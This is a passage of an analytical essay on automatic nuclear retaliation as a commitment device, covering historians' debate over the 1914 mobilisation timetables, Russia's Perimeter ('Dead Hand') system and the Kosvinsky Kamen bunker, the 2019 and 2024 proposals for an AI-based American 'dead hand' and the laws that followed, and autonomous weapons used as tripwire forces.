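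The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that military plans took the decision out of politicians' hands. His essay in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) argues that Russian leaders knew the preparations they ordered on 24 and 25 July could provoke Germany, and therefore tried to keep them secret. He thinks it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilisation on 30 July cut off negotiations that might have succeeded. But those negotiations had begun only because military measures had made war a real danger. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had treated Russia's stance as a bluff. On 29 July he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary, and at three the next morning he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution.

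Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, rejects the timetable explanation altogether. In each capital, at most about a dozen people weighed the options and chose war, and the generals' demands for mobilisation had no effect until the politicians had decided. Tsar Nicholas II and Kaiser Wilhelm II each said no to war at one point, but their advisers persuaded them to change their minds. Italy read the terms of its alliance with Germany and Austria-Hungary and declared itself neutral.

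This evidence is hard to reconcile with Taylor's claim that the timetables imposed the war. It is compatible with a weaker version, which Trachtenberg largely accepts, that the plans put whoever waited at a disadvantage and so left less time for diplomacy. Historians still disagree about the rest. In a reply to Trachtenberg, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war while it could still win one, which would make the order of the mobilisations irrelevant. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* observes that each consensus in this debate has been short-lived.

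If Taylor was right, machines would reproduce the danger of 1914 with less room to stop. Ham points out in *War by train timetable* that the trains, once moving, were difficult but not technically impossible to stop. If Trachtenberg and Herwig are right, 1914 is poor evidence that automatic plans cause wars, because the plans were not automatic. It is then better evidence that leaders had many chances to stop even under rigid plans, and went to war anyway.

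A visible Russian machine might even have prevented the war. If Berlin had known in early July that an attack on Serbia would automatically bring in Russia, it could not have counted on Russia bluffing and might have restrained Vienna weeks earlier. But Copeland argues that German leaders wanted war. If he is right, the machine would have guaranteed them one and let them blame Russia for it.

In either case, machines would have removed the option Bethmann used on 30 July, when he tried too late to change course after learning that the other side was serious. Two governments that had each switched on an irrevocable system could learn a week ahead that they were heading for war, agree that it was a mistake, and still be unable to prevent it.

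## What does Russia's Perimeter system do, and whom was it meant to convince?

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is the closest any state has come to building a doomsday machine. It entered service in January 1985, and Russia still operates it. In 2019, two American writers proposed something similar for the United States. By most accounts, the Soviet version left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker, although its Western nickname, the Dead Hand, suggests a computer that fires the missiles once everyone in Moscow is dead. Moscow also told its adversaries nothing about the system, even though a deterrent normally depends on adversaries knowing it exists.

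Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, complains that people use the names "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" loosely. He explains in *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026) that Perimeter is one of several communication systems for delivering a launch order, while the Dead Hand is a general approach to nuclear command that lets Soviet, and now Russian, forces retaliate after losing their leaders. The bunker inside Mount Kosvinsky Kamen in the Urals, which made headlines in September 2026, is one of many reserve command posts that could give the order.

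### From warning to launch

According to Podvig, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The early-warning system detects an attack, and the leadership issues a "preliminary command". This launches nothing, but it enables the command posts to transmit a launch order later.
2. The command posts wait for that order from the central command post.
3. If no order comes, a reserve post checks two things: whether it has lost contact with the leadership, and whether there is positive confirmation of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
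4. If both are true, the reserve post can issue the launch order on its own authority.
5. Command rockets, which carry radio equipment instead of warheads, take off and broadcast the order as they fly over the country.
6. Silo-based missiles that have survived the attack launch automatically, without their crews doing anything. Later versions of the system also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

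Machines therefore perform most of the tasks at the start and end of the process, but officers in the reserve post make the decision at step 4, so the Soviet system is semi-automatic.

Those officers would have little reason to hesitate. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), a Wired magazine article, describes a soldier alone underground with a checklist and every sign that the enemy has just destroyed his country. But when Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had helped build the system, what he would do in that position, he replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

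### Who says so?

Much of what the public knows about the Soviet system comes from Yarynich, who was the source for Bruce Blair, the American nuclear expert who first disclosed it. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Yarynich later clarified how much of the system was automatic. Its command rockets transmitted an order that other missiles carried out without human involvement, but people in a protected command post still made the final decision. David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* likewise describes a fully automatic design that Soviet planners considered and dropped in favour of one with duty officers.

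These accounts agree, but they are not entirely independent, since Blair, Thompson and Hoffman all drew on Yarynich. The best check on them is a 1985 Soviet document in which Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's defence industry department, complained that a proposal for fully automatic retaliation had not received enough attention. He would hardly have written this if the system had already been fully automatic.

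Other details are less certain. Yarynich told Thompson that ground-based sensors would detect a devastating blow, but nobody outside the programme knows how many explosions they must detect, how long the line to Moscow must be dead, or how the system distinguishes a cut cable from the loss of the country's leaders. A rival could not have learned exactly what would trigger the response from any public source.

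### The automatic versions

Soviet planners considered at least two ways of taking the officers out.

| Version | What would launch the command rockets | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Leaders activate the system in advance, and the rockets go unless an order to stop arrives within a set period | Planners abandoned it at the design stage |
| Crisis switch | Leaders put the system into automatic mode when war seems imminent, and confirmation of an attack then suffices | Belyakov pressed for it in 1985, but the leadership did not adopt it |
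| Duty officers | People in a central or reserve command post give the order | The Soviet Union deployed it |

The timer treats silence as an attack, so a leader who switched it on and then lost communications for some innocent reason would have been unable to call it off. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports, citing Podvig's book on Russian forces, that Soviet planners gave up the idea because of the risk that nobody could stop the process. A commitment device, however, needs to be impossible to stop in this way.

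The crisis switch is much closer to the theory of commitment. Under the proposal, the leadership would have officially notified the Americans when it switched the system to automatic retaliation, although they would have had only Moscow's word for it.

Podvig presumes that the switch would have worked by sending the preliminary command at the start of the crisis, while normally the leadership sends it only after detecting missiles. In a two-week crisis, the system would then have been armed 672 times as long as during a half-hour missile flight, leaving far more time for an accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb to be mistaken for an attack.

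Podvig's statements on automation seem to conflict. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", a remark The Insider quotes. In 2026 he writes that an automatic mode existed in the 1980s as a capability. The statements can both be true if the first is about the command rockets, which only pass on an order, and the second is about the wider command system, which could in principle generate the order by itself. He has found no document showing that the Soviet Union ever operated the system in that mode.

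### Why keep a deterrent secret?

A secret system cannot make a threat more credible, so the Soviet Union's silence about Perimeter counts against the idea that it built the system to convince Washington of its resolve. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons for the secrecy: Soviet officials were extremely secretive in general, they worried that the Americans could disable the system if they knew about it, and they had built it partly "to deter themselves".

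A leader who sees missiles on a screen may think he must launch now or never, because the attack will kill him and cut off his forces. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate without him, he can wait to see whether the missiles are real. Yarynich told Thompson that the system removed "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military".

A rough calculation shows how this might work. In the earlier example of a tense crisis, an alarm had a 72% chance of being real. Suppose a leader counts starting a war over a false alarm as a loss of 100, and being unable to strike back after a real attack as a loss of 50. If he launches at once, his expected loss is 0.28 × 100 = 28. If he waits, and a real attack has a 90% chance of preventing retaliation, his expected loss is 0.72 × 0.9 × 50 ≈ 32, so he launches. If Perimeter cuts that 90% to 10%, his expected loss from waiting falls below 4, so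 he waits. For this purpose, Soviet leaders must believe that Perimeter works, but the Americans don't need to know it exists.

This attractive account may deserve some suspicion. It rests largely on what Thompson learned in interviews 25 years after the event, and a man who helped build a doomsday system has reason to remember it as a safety measure. Podvig also dates the Soviet preference for riding out an attack before retaliating to the early 1970s, well before Perimeter entered service. Perimeter therefore can't have created that policy, though it may have made it less risky for the leaders who had to follow it.

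The evidence that Soviet leaders feared a decapitation strike is firmer. The National Security Archive has published a speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made it the agency's "main objective" from 1981 not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack. Other documents show that in 1983 senior people in Soviet intelligence, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, that the West would strike first under cover of a NATO exercise.

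That scare can't be the whole explanation either, because work on Perimeter began in the 1970s. But the assumption behind the scare was older. According to interviews that the Archive published as *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, Soviet planning models assumed that NATO would strike first. In Khodorkovsky's account, the nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis says that the leaders of such a hierarchical state also feared that everything beneath them would collapse if they died.

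So Perimeter was most likely meant to ensure retaliation after a decapitating strike, which would in turn have eased the pressure to launch on warning. The two are hard to separate, since any system that reliably retaliates even if the leaders are killed also gives them a reason to wait.

The secrecy may still have been a mistake. Perimeter should have deterred any American planner who thought that a strike on Moscow would leave the missiles without orders, but he would have learned of it only when the command rockets took off. *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, from ABC News, reports that when Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey answered, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." It also reports that top officials in both countries were reluctant to discuss the subject, so Woolsey may have known more than he admitted.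 If his surprise was genuine, Perimeter had done little to frighten the people it might have deterred.

### The bunker under the mountain

On 26 September 2026 The Sunday Times, the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center published a joint investigation of the Kosvinsky Kamen bunker, which the Russian military calls Object 1335 or "Grot". The Dossier Center is a Russian research group founded by Khodorkovsky, an exiled businessman and opponent of Putin. According to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), its reporters spent months in 2024 copying more than two million documents from a public database of Russian military purchases. They used automated scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus because the authorities kept trying to restrict access.

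The documents show thousands of orders for Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024, including enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. The Insider adds that the records mention at least 24 underground chambers, that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart, and that some air filters protect against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. The rock at the site has the unusual advantage of letting through the radio frequencies that the command post needs.

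Danwatch presents this as the revival of a site that military analysts had long thought dormant. Podvig disagrees. "You cannot reactivate the Dead Hand since it has never been deactivated," he writes, and he points to a poster, found by the Dossier Center, on the history of the unit in the mountain. According to the poster, engineers proposed such a command post between 1975 and 1980, tested the rock in 1981 and started construction in 1982, and work has continued to the present day.

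Russian officers have published some of the later history. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, worked on Perimeter in the 1970s and led its modernisation from 2005 to 2010. He says Putin signed a secret decree for a new control component in May 2005, according to UNITED24 Media's *Putin's Secret Mountain Bunker Is Key Node in Russia's "Dead Hand"*. Engineers had tested the component and delivered it to the mountain by 2010. In 2022 Khalin described work to put the automation on experimental combat duty, and a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. These accounts are compatible with Podvig's view, since a country can bring a new command post into service without ever having switched off the old arrangements.

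The purchases show that Russia has built something very large and very well protected, but not whether a person or a program gives the launch order, since construction at the mountain would require the same cement either way. The purpose of particular parts of the site is also unconfirmed, as the Russian business broadcaster BFM.ru (2026) notes in its report on the Sunday Times story.

### Can Russia now skip the last human decision?

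The claim about automation comes from Khalin, who wrote in *Veteran Missileman*, a military newspaper, that Russia's leaders now had the means to retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode". Khodorkovsky explains that "automated" here means semi-automatic, with a person making the final decision. In automatic mode, the leadership activates the system in advance, and no officer in the bunker has to make a decision afterwards. In 2026 Khalin wrote again that the facility had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike".

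Khalin was in a position to know, at least until 2010. But he describes what the system can do, and UNITED24 Media reports that the documents contain no evidence that Russia has operated it fully automatically. Someone in the leadership would still have to choose that mode.

Podvig accepts that the capability may exist but denies that it is new. He argues that no evidence suggests the upgrade has changed the basic principles of Russian command and control. He also doubts that it matters much whether an officer turns a key after seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the launch circuit. He worries about automation earlier in the process, where computers assess the warning data and leaders decide on the preliminary command. People who act automatically at that stage may add no more safety than a program would.

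His argument is persuasive as far as credibility is concerned. Even if an officer in the bunker would obey his checklist only half the time, that probability is more than five times the 9.1% threshold in the deterrence game, so replacing the officer with a circuit adds almost nothing to deterrence.

The officer could matter more for safety than Podvig allows. He cites an episode from Yarynich's book in which the central command post of the missile forces sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division went through the procedure and raised its readiness, because the others recognised the error. Those crews had heard no explosions, so they had more reason for doubt than an officer in the bunker would have. But if the sensors had registered an accident as an attack while the lines to Moscow were down, that officer would be the last person able to notice the error.

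### A secret that officials now mention

Russian officials have become more open about the system. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, told President Trump to remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be". The two were quarrelling over Trump's deadline for ending the war in Ukraine. Trump soon ordered nuclear submarines to be deployed, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*.

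Medvedev did not name any act that would trigger a launch, so Trump did not learn what to avoid. Medvedev also did not say that anyone had switched the system on, and the word "fabled" left open whether it existed. His threat was more like Nixon's attempts to seem dangerous than like Kahn's machine, and Trump responded publicly with a show of force.

After the investigation appeared, Russian state media treated the Dead Hand openly as a deterrent. Yesina's *Russia Has Modernised the "Perimeter" Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026), published by the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, says that nobody even contemplates a nuclear attack on Russia, and treats this as proof that the system works. But nobody would contemplate one if Russia had only its submarines, either. The article also claims that artificial intelligence decides when to launch the command rockets, and that leaders can activate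 the system on a timer, the option that Podvig says planners abandoned during the design. It gives no source for either claim, and it quotes a developer called "Vladimir Yarynin", apparently meaning Valery Yarynich.

Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired colonel, gave a more precise message on the state news channel Vesti, in Tyulyubaeva's *Expert Khodaryonok Explained the Purpose of Russia's "Perimeter" System* (2026). He said the likely adversary imagines that it could escape retaliation by paralysing the Russian leadership with a strike, and that Perimeter exists to make sure this never happens. Western experts see a similar motive in the construction work. Lewis told the investigators that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities, and Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, mentioned the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Podvig sees no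 sign of paranoia, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

Khodaryonok warns that Russia can retaliate even when its leaders are dead, and the warning works equally well whether an officer or a computer gives the order. To convince Washington that a computer would give it, a government would have to state plainly that the computer was switched on, as the 1985 proposal envisaged, and then find a way to prove it. A retired general's article in a newspaper for missile veterans is neither such a statement nor proof.

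## What was the 2019 proposal for an American "dead hand", and what became of it?

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two deterrence specialists who had worked on nuclear weapons for the American government or military, suggested that the United States might need an automatic nuclear response of its own to save time. In 2024 they published a second version, which would also have worked as a commitment device. Neither became policy, and Congress has since moved towards an explicit ban.

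### Six minutes to decide

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, published in the online national security magazine *War on the Rocks*, that new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time a president would have to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers of the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States. Missiles later cut this to between 15 and 30 minutes. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, according to a RAND engineer they quote. Stealthy cruise missiles are slower, but radar might not detect them at all.

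They considered three remedies:

- **A stronger second strike.** The United States would put its land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, so that it could absorb an attack it had not seen coming. Many Americans would die before it responded, and the Pentagon would have to redo a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.
- **Pre-emption.** Better intelligence would show that an adversary was about to attack, and the president would strike first. They thought this contrary to American values but perhaps better than the destruction of American society.
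- **Equal danger.** The United States would place missiles near its adversaries' borders or coasts, leaving their leaders as little time as its own and giving them a reason to negotiate. They believed this logic had produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

The fourth option was a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and send the order.

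The proposed American system would make more of the decisions than Perimeter does. The Soviet system passes on a launch order after checking that a catastrophe has occurred, while the American one would assess the incoming attack and choose the response itself. It would also act on weaker evidence. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion.

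Lowther and McGiffin were less attached to the idea than their title suggests. They wrote that AI might relieve the time pressure "to a small degree" and that its failures were numerous. They said it was "not our primary concern" whether the United States built such a system or chose another path. They mainly wanted to show that the existing modernisation plan did nothing about the lost minutes.

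Their argument is about speed and survival, and doesn't depend on anyone doubting an American president's resolve.

### The 2024 version

The second article, Lowther and McGiffin (2024), in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, describes the system in more detail:

1. After the election, in peacetime, the president goes through possible attacks with advisers and picks a response to each. Officials enter these choices into the system.
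2. Algorithms of different designs assess the data from the sensors. All the algorithms that perform a given task must agree before the result goes any further. If they disagree, a person steps in.
3. In manual mode, the system shows the president the response that best fits his earlier choice, and he decides what to do.
4. In automatic mode, the system matches the attack to the closest scenario and authorises the response itself.

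Part of their case is that presidents are badly prepared. A president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, possibly while running for a bunker, and would never have practised, because presidents don't take part in the military's nuclear exercises. This is a good argument for making presidents rehearse, but they could do that, and even record their preferences, without an automatic mode.

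Requiring the algorithms to agree also makes an automatic response to a real attack less likely. Suppose there are five, each recognises 98% of real attacks, and they make their mistakes independently. All five will then agree in only about 90% of real attacks, and the rest will go to a person, who now has even less time than before. An adversary that would rather face a hesitant human could also try to cause a disagreement by corrupting the data going to just one algorithm.

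Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI the authority to make decisions. That claim is hard to accept for the automatic mode. The president would have chosen the possible responses in advance, but the software would decide whether an attack was happening and which response it called for.

### From saving time to tying hands

Under the proposal, the president could switch the system to automatic in a nuclear crisis and tell the adversary that it would respond to any strike on the United States. The aim is to encourage restraint.

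This announcement makes the system a commitment device, since one meant only to make up for lost time could stay secret. The proposal for a crisis switch that the Soviet leadership declined to adopt in 1985 also included such an announcement.

The proposal would commit a president more firmly in a fast attack than in a slow one. Lowther and McGiffin describe no lock on the switch, so a president could presumably return the system to manual mode whenever he had second thoughts. He might not have time to do that if missiles were six minutes away, but he would have plenty if the attack developed over days. The adversary would also have only the president's word for which mode the system was in.

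It is unclear what doubt the announcement would remove, because most people already believe that the United States would retaliate if its cities were destroyed. Retaliation is less certain after a small strike, perhaps on one remote base, because a president might absorb it rather than risk the cities. An automatic response could make a difference there, and since the president can choose a limited response to a limited attack, the automatic threat would not have to be all-out war.

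But the software would then have to distinguish a limited attack from the start of a larger one while the missiles were still in the air. Lowther and McGiffin wrote in 2019 that hypersonic glide vehicles can disguise their target until the last few seconds of flight. These weapons, which are supposed to make the system necessary, would also make it hard for the system to select the right response.

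### Has the time really shrunk?

Within a month, Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, denied that the strategic picture had changed much. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) explains that the Avangard, Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle, gives leaders more warning than an ordinary intercontinental missile because it is slower over a long flight. Leaders would not know exactly where the vehicles would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten ports and coastal cities but not inland targets such as an air base in Nebraska. In his view, Russia built such weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as Vladimir Putin had openly said.

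O'Brien concedes that a submarine off the coast could fire cruise missiles at Washington with little warning, but he replies that this has been true for decades and that the United States dealt with it by dispersing its leaders and command posts. Lowther and McGiffin's most alarming figure, the six minutes, was for hypersonic cruise missiles, which they described as still under development in 2019.

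O'Brien also doubted that a computer could cope with the data. The proposal had mentioned the program that became the world's best Go player, but a Go program always has the exact position of every stone. In a crisis, an adversary has good reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy them. O'Brien asked how a system tolerant enough to ignore such disturbances would do its job any better than people do.

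### Submarines and other ways to buy time

The strongest reason not to hurry is that some American missile submarines are always at sea, where a first strike is unlikely to find them. Michael Horowitz told Field that this was the main reason he thought the United States would not build an AI-based launch system.

Field notes Lowther and McGiffin's objection that a second strike means a first strike has already happened. That is true, but a faster launch would not stop the incoming missiles. At best, it could destroy weapons the adversary had not yet fired. Most of the deaths that Lowther and McGiffin count against the second-strike option would also occur under the automatic system.

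A small chance of retaliation by the submarines would also be enough to deter an attack, since 9.1% was enough in the deterrence game. Some land-based missiles might survive a first strike as well. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of missiles in silos do. Because many Russian silos would be empty by then, the United States could have more warheads for each remaining target than before the attack.

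This could change if submarines became easy to find. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that AI able to track them reliably would undermine confidence in retaliation and tempt states to strike first. He adds that the problem would be worse if states paired such tracking with automated launch.

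Submarines also need someone to give the order. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, and restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft so that he could stay in the air longer. He also mentions a "letter of last resort", the sealed instructions that British prime ministers write for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. Such a letter records a choice the leader made in peacetime, much like the first step of the 2024 proposal. But a submarine commander reads it after losing contact with home and can take time to confirm what has happened, so retaliation doesn't depend on software judging an attack within minutes.

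"Decide-under-attack", the delayed order that the president can still cancel, lies between the two. The president chooses after a warning and can tailor the order to the particular attack, for example by readying submarines and land-based missiles while keeping bombers on the ground. Falcone and colleagues argue that it would also discourage an adversary from trying to paralyse the president with confusing data, since he could order a response without being certain.

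Unlike the dead hand, the posture would not cover a cruise missile strike that destroyed the White House without warning, because nobody would have given the delayed order. A president could give the order at the start of a crisis, but that would be close to Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode. The main difference is that people would still carry out the launch.

### Would people overrule the machine?

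Manual mode may not be as much safer than automatic mode as it sounds. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they trusted it anyway, and afterwards told the researchers there had been other evidence when there had been none. Horowitz worried that "the Petrov of the future doesn't use his judgment", or that nobody would be in Petrov's position.

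A president in manual mode would find the recommendation especially persuasive because it would be his own earlier decision. With a few minutes left, he might find it easier to confirm that decision than to explain to himself why he had been wrong in peacetime.

Some of the critics wanted to use AI differently. Four months before the dead hand article, Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, examined whether an algorithm could provide compelling evidence that an alert was false and so support restraint. O'Brien thought AI could help intelligence analysts connect scattered facts. In 1962 American photographs showed the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. The CIA connected these facts only in January 1963, after American commanders had planned to bomb and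 invade the island.

Errors in these uses are easier to recover from. If an algorithm wrongly advises waiting, a country with submarines at sea can still retaliate, but nobody can recall a missile that an algorithm has wrongly launched.

### The official answer

Shanahan, who was still running the Pentagon's AI centre when the article came out, rejected its conclusion a month later. "My immediate answer is 'No. We do not,'" he told a conference, according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He had just said that nobody was keener than he was on bringing AI into the Defense Department, but that nuclear command was the one area where he paused. His centre had no part in modernising nuclear command.

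The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out American nuclear policy, formally committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond launching weapons to assessing an attack.

The United States was less consistent in its diplomacy. Shanahan notes that the State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI called for human control of nuclear decisions, but that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, reached a non-binding agreement that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

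Congress addressed the matter in its annual defence policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, enacted in December 2024, says that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command. The 2022 review came earlier, so Section 1638 was at most the first such policy in law.

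The wording closely fits the 2024 proposal. Even if the president's peacetime choices count as his decision, the automatic mode would carry them out without human action. But the section only states a policy, with no penalty and no limit on spending. It also applies to artificial intelligence, so a lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover a launch computer running a few hand-written rules.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

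The military has adopted the less controversial half of Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to speed up decisions, but that the AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, seems to contain no rules on nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists rules on cybersecurity, model testing and Chinese software, but none on launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* lists none either, although both are overviews and could have omitted a minor clause. The Federation reports that the act permanently requires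 at least 400 deployed intercontinental missiles and 450 launch facilities. The vulnerability of this force originally led the United States to plan for launching under attack.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went much further. Its draft of the 2027 act would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. A separate Senate bill, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to execute a launch.

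| Text | Legal force | Would it rule out the automatic mode? |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Policy of one administration, which a later one can change | Yes, because nobody would be in the loop between warning and launch |
| Section 1638 of the 2025 act | Statement of policy in law, without penalties | Yes in principle, if the software counts as AI |
| Senate committee's draft 2027 act | Draft | Probably, though a supporter could say that the president had already made the decision in peacetime |
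| Separate Senate bill | Bill | Yes, because it covers carrying out the launch |

The draft was not yet law in the autumn. On 15 October, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the version that the full House had passed with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*. A week later, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong limits in the final text in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

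The committee's ban would still allow AI in much of the process, including the choice of nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban as well. Shanahan considers automated launch authority one of the gravest risks but also one of the easiest to forbid. He is more concerned about AI in intelligence and conventional systems that shapes what a president believes without the president knowing. The Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, and many others feed information into them.

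A ban would also make the announcement in Lowther and McGiffin's plan harder to believe. A president who declared in a crisis that the automatic mode was on would be claiming to have built something illegal, and an adversary might reasonably take this for a bluff. The committee's draft would extend part of the same principle to autonomous weapons in general by requiring a way for people to intervene or shut them down, which a commitment device is supposed to lack.

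## Do autonomous conventional weapons work as commitments?

Conventional threats are easier to carry out than nuclear ones, so a state has less need of a machine to make them credible. A government that would never start a nuclear war over a border town might well shell the troops who had seized it. But a conventional threat has to be more certain, because the attacker would lose less in a war. In the deterrence game, an attacker that stands to gain 10 and would lose 100 in a war holds back if the risk of war exceeds 9.1%. If it would lose only 20 in a conventional war, the risk must exceed 33%.

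Some response to an attack is certain with an automatic gun, because nobody can persuade it not to fire. But using machines also weakens the threat of a longer fight, since few people mourn a machine and its owner has little reason to fight on after losing one.

### Soldiers as a tripwire

Schelling wrote that the Western troops in West Berlin could "die heroically". They were a tripwire force, which is meant to deter an attack because its soldiers' deaths would make it hard for their country to stay out of the war.

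An automatic weapon is certain to respond, but only with the ammunition it has. A garrison deters almost entirely by creating a chance of a much larger war, rather than through its own resistance. An attacker will still take a prize worth 10 if a line of automatic guns is certain to inflict a loss of 5. A garrison that creates a one-in-five chance of a war with a loss of 100 will deter the attacker, because the expected loss is 20.

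Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that the deaths of soldiers stationed as a tripwire would reliably bring their country into a war. The killing of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993 led the United States to withdraw. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell. In one survey, people disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had already died, but a series of surveys that tested for tripwire effects more directly found limited effects or none.

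Even if the deaths would create pressure to intervene, an attacker may hope to win before help arrives. Reiter and Poast's main case is Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked for permission to invade the South in March 1949, Stalin asked how many American troops were there, was told up to 20,000, and refused. By that September, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, saying that "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses".

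Stalin may instead have concluded that the United States would not fight, perhaps because of Acheson's speech about the defence perimeter. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin kept insisting on speed and secrecy. They do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.

They also reject the Berlin example, because archives opened since the Cold War show no Soviet plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency. The lack of a plan is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a very effective deterrent might have stopped anyone from drawing one up.

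*Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues the opposite, that nationalism makes even a small force tie its government's hands. In *Being There*, Gartzke and Kagotani (2017) found that American forces on an ally's soil strengthened deterrence, but that deterrence failed more often when more American forces were near the ally's territory but not on it. It is hard to tell from this whether the forces on allied soil helped because they put lives at stake or because they added firepower. The difference is important for machines, which can supply only firepower.

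Leaders may not want the tripwire effect. Reiter (2025) argues in *Tripwire Force Deployments* that during the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, the US government saw that soldiers' deaths could draw the country into war, so it took steps to make such deaths less likely.

### Replacing the soldiers

Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagines a congressional report that urges the Pentagon to replace American soldiers on the Korean border with robotic sentries. The sentries might fight as well as the soldiers, but an American president could ignore their destruction with little political damage. South Korea might therefore trust the American commitment less and build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear weapons.

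Leys compares public reactions to two incidents from 2016. Iran's detention of ten American sailors in January caused an outcry, while China's seizure of a US Navy underwater drone in December drew a muted response. He expects that using machines to patrol disputed territory would make crises less dangerous but more frequent, because leaders would send patrols they would not have risked with pilots.

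One solution is to keep the soldiers and add machines to help them, which Leys thinks might slightly strengthen the commitment. The other, which he calls a "doomsday device approach", is for the United States to program its weapons to strike North Korean targets if, for example, enough North Korean troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea that Washington would not call off the strike, the weapons would cut all contact with American commanders as soon as they decided to attack.

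This would answer the objection that nobody would mourn destroyed robots, because the robots would start the larger war themselves. But a software fault or a big military exercise could also start it. The commitment would also have a gap, because the weapons would still follow orders until their software triggered a strike. A president who saw North Korean troops gathering could switch the system off before they crossed the border.

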